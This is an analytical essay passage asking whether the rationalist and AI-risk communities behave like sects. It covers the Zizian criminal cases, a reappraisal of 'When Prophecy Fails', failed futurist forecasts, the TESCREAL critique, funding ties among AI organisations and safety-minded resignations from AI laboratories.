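The small group that outsiders call the Zizians formed around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had spent time among the rationalists and then turned against them. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others during a protest outside a CFAR retreat. Police and prosecutors have since linked the group to six deaths, including those of two of its own members. Ian Leslie, who writes the newsletter *The Ruffian*, notes that most rationalists are appalled by the group.

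According to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, seven people with ties to the group were in jail in February 2026, and none of their cases had gone to trial. Head Topics' *Zizians Cult Linked to Six Deaths Explored in Andy Ngo's Book* lists the main charges as of November 2026 and says that all the defendants have pleaded not guilty.

| Defendant | Main charge |
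|---|---|
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Attempted murder of their landlord, Curtis Lind, in California in 2022, and murder over the death of Emma Borhanian, a member whom Lind shot during the same confrontation |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents in Pennsylvania in December 2022 |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind in January 2025 |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of the border agent David Maland in Vermont in January 2025 |

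Prosecutors did not charge Zajko until June 2026, according to Ramer's *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*. Youngblut could face the death penalty, and *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) describes the judge's impatience at the slow exchange of evidence in her case. The defence disputes the official account of the traffic stop that led to the shooting, and Youngblut's lawyer wrote that agents already knew her companion's visa was valid when they decided to detain the pair by force (NEPM, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*, 2026). LaSota faces gun charges, and *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported in November that she would represent herself. LaSota's lawyers had denied in court filings that the group was a cult.

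Outsiders know little about how the group worked. Brennan found no former members to interview and calls any account of its inner life speculative, but still writes with great confidence that members turned to violence because they believed an obscure version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, in which the right response to a threat is always to escalate. Members did argue for this view for years. But Brennan assumes that they committed the violence, which no court has yet found.

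Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If the charge against him is true, someone with the loose connection typical of an audience cult acted like a member of a violent sect. The case would then be a warning that a few readers may act on extreme ideas. It is poor evidence about the rest of the community, just as a murder by a handful of animal-rights activists would be poor evidence about vegans.

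### What happens when prophecy fails?

People who mock movements for missing their predicted dates have long cited *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, told her followers that a flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue them first. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group in disguise. The psychologists predicted that members who had made sacrifices for the belief and had one another's support would keep it after it failed, and would try harder to convert others. According to the book, this happened. When no saucer came, Martin said she had received a message that the group's goodness had saved the world, and members who had avoided reporters began to telephone them.

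Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the time to give a very different account. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months before the deadline, sending announcements to editors, planning a book and pressing their message on visiting teenagers. The psychologists also judged similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man selling cemetery plots, which *When Prophecy Fails* presents as part of a quiet period. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, which the book cites as an example of vigorous recruiting.

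The observers also helped produce the result. Martin's group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the crucial night he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. She wrote the message about the world being saved only after he came back and announced that his doubts were gone. Within months she told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a physical rescue, and the group broke up.

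Some readers find Kelly's case weaker than he does. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas accepts that the study had ethical problems but points out that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly replies in his paper that only continued belief in the specific prophecy should count. In the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a reader suspected Kelly of overstating the discrepancy but admitted to having read neither the book nor the documents.

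Martin's later messages support Gulyas on this point. Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* opens with one from 1985, attributed to her under the pseudonym Festinger gave her. It warns that "floods shall be as raging torrents" and promises that the obedient will not be harmed. Martin had dropped the date and the saucers but kept the flood. In Lakatos's terms, she protected the core of her beliefs by making them impossible to test.

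Studies of other groups do not show that a failed prediction usually makes believers recruit harder. Kelly cites research on Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses in which recruitment or conviction stayed the same or fell. Melton concluded that religious groups usually survive such failures, but Kelly found that two of Melton's five examples collapsed at once and a third lost many members. Surviving groups are also easier to study, so published cases probably overstate how often groups survive.

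### Failed dates among the futurists

In 1974 O'Neill wrote that ten thousand people could be living in a space colony as early as 1988. Enthusiasts founded the L5 Society to bring this about. They were still far from that goal in 1987, when the society merged with a more conventional space organisation and their movement became less ambitious and more ordinary.

Yudkowsky made a similar failed prediction. In about 2001 he expected the Singularity Institute to build a machine more intelligent than humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". By 2010 he was not close and had stopped trying, but he was reaching far more people through LessWrong, which looks like what Festinger would have predicted. However, in essays written in 2008 he called his early plans a grave mistake and said he had recognised it years before the deadline. He turned to writing partly because he had concluded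 that the problem needed more and better researchers. In 2022 Garfinkel was able to put this and other failed predictions before Yudkowsky's own followers, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum arguing that readers should defer to Yudkowsky less. Many readers agreed, while others thought it unfair to count what Yudkowsky had written at about twenty.

*AI 2027* published new estimates after criticism and explained what had changed. Kurzweil has been less willing to concede mistakes. When his forecast about life expectancy failed, he moved the date.

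None of these cases closely matches Martin's group, because nobody gathered on a particular night to wait for a superintelligence. Most forecasters now give probabilities for a range of dates. This is more honest than naming a day, but it also means they avoid the shock that broke up Martin's group. A community that forecasts this way has to decide for itself when to admit error, so it needs critics who track how accurate its forecasts are.

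### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to some of the communities around the Singularity, treat these communities as one movement. They invented the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread intelligence through the universe, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

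In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They think racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes have survived along with those values. In their view, this has led to systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power, while companies talk about "safety" to avoid accountability. They recommend that researchers build systems for well-defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of a machine meant to do everything. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the article on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an answer to how AGI became such a dominant goal.

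Transhumanism has historical links to both eugenics and longtermism. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom all wrote on the Extropians' email list, and Bostrom later became one of the main thinkers behind longtermism. In 2023 he apologised for a racist message he had sent to the list in 1996.

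In 2023, Hughes and a co-author replied that the thesis resembles a conspiracy theory and leaves out the left-wing tradition within transhumanism. Brennan, in an earlier article, also objected to treating such different groups as a unit. Some people the acronym covers want to build superintelligence as fast as possible, some want to ban it, and many effective altruists spend their time on malaria. As in the comparison with religion, the argument from origins is inconclusive. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher founded much of modern statistics and were all eugenicists, but nobody rejects the correlation coefficient for that reason. Researchers can measure directly whether today's AI systems discriminate, and any discrimination would matter just as much if AGI had no connection with eugenics.

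The acronym is more useful as a description of who knows whom. Several of these communities share members, and an idea that starts in one soon reaches the others. When people from three of them endorse the same forecast, their endorsements shouldn't count as three independent judgments. But the overlap doesn't show that the members obey a common authority, which is what would make them a sect in Wallis's sense.

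### Money, houses and resignations

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Its grant notice disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its director at the time, Holden Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing these facts, but they show that a funder can have close personal and professional ties to the people it funds. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works.

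Members of such a circle can suffer for dissenting even if nobody sets out to punish them. Suppose a young researcher depends on one funder for a salary, rents a room from colleagues and meets nearly all their friends at work. If the researcher decides that the case for a coming superintelligence is weak, the next grant may go to someone else simply because the funder cares about other questions. Brennan reports that an interviewee who knew many dysfunctional groups thought members' experiences depended largely on whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. The wider community sometimes made things worse. Staff of unpopular organisations such as Leverage had to defend their work at parties, so they stopped going and lost touch with outsiders.

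Open disagreement is also common, sometimes with money at stake. In 2017 Yudkowsky accepted $100 from Bryan Caplan, promising to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists in 2030. He and Christiano publicly recorded different odds that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the result favoured Yudkowsky. In 2022 Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, published a long list of gaps in the argument that AI will destroy humanity. LessWrong readers received the post warmly and she kept her place in the community, though she still took the danger seriously.

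Laboratory staff have taken greater risks. In 2024 Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, refused even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the demand after the story came out.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken", according to an October article in Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. That month the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged staff who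 put safety first to leave the leading laboratories. Evan Hubinger stayed in charge of alignment science at Anthropic, though he said publicly that he put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10 percent.

These cases show that people can contradict a powerful employer and leave, but they are weaker evidence about whether people can contradict beliefs they share with their friends. Coxon left because he took the danger from superhuman AI very seriously, and many people in the communities around LessWrong would have admired him for it. People who left after deciding that superhuman AI was a fantasy would be a better test, but they tend to leave without announcing it, so nobody knows how many there are or how their friends treated them.

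### Would an ordinary scientific school pass?

Scientific fields have leaders whom others hesitate to contradict. In a 2019 paper, the economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues studied 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After a scientist's death, former collaborators published less in the field, while papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by about 8 percent. The newcomers' papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have stayed away while the leader was alive, although nobody had forbidden them to enter.

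Ordinary researchers also lose something by leaving. A doctoral student who rejects the supervisor's theory may lose a reference, a place in the laboratory and years of work. In many laboratories, people work sixty hours a week together and marry one another. The columnist Ross Douthat, in a passage quoted in *The Cult Deficit*, goes further and argues that every truly innovative project is somewhat like a cult. He draws on the investor Peter Thiel, who was hardly neutral, since he was for years one of the Singularity Institute's main donors. Intense loyalty, which was plentiful at Leverage, may well help a small group pursue an unpopular idea, whether the idea is good or bad.

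The history of *When Prophecy Fails* shows how badly an ordinary field can do on the fourth question. Leading psychologists wrote the book, and others taught its story for decades. The Debrief notes that the observers made up about a third of the group they observed, which a careful reader could have worked out from the book. Kelly points out that Martin and her main followers were easy to find, and that anyone could have read the magazines in which she backed away from the prophecy.

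Kelly had no funding for the work and no university post, but he could correct the record because Festinger's papers were in a university archive and a journal in the field was willing to print what he found. An outsider could do something similar with LessWrong, where most of the arguments since 2009 are still online. It would be much harder to do this with the groups at Leverage that hid their research even from one another.
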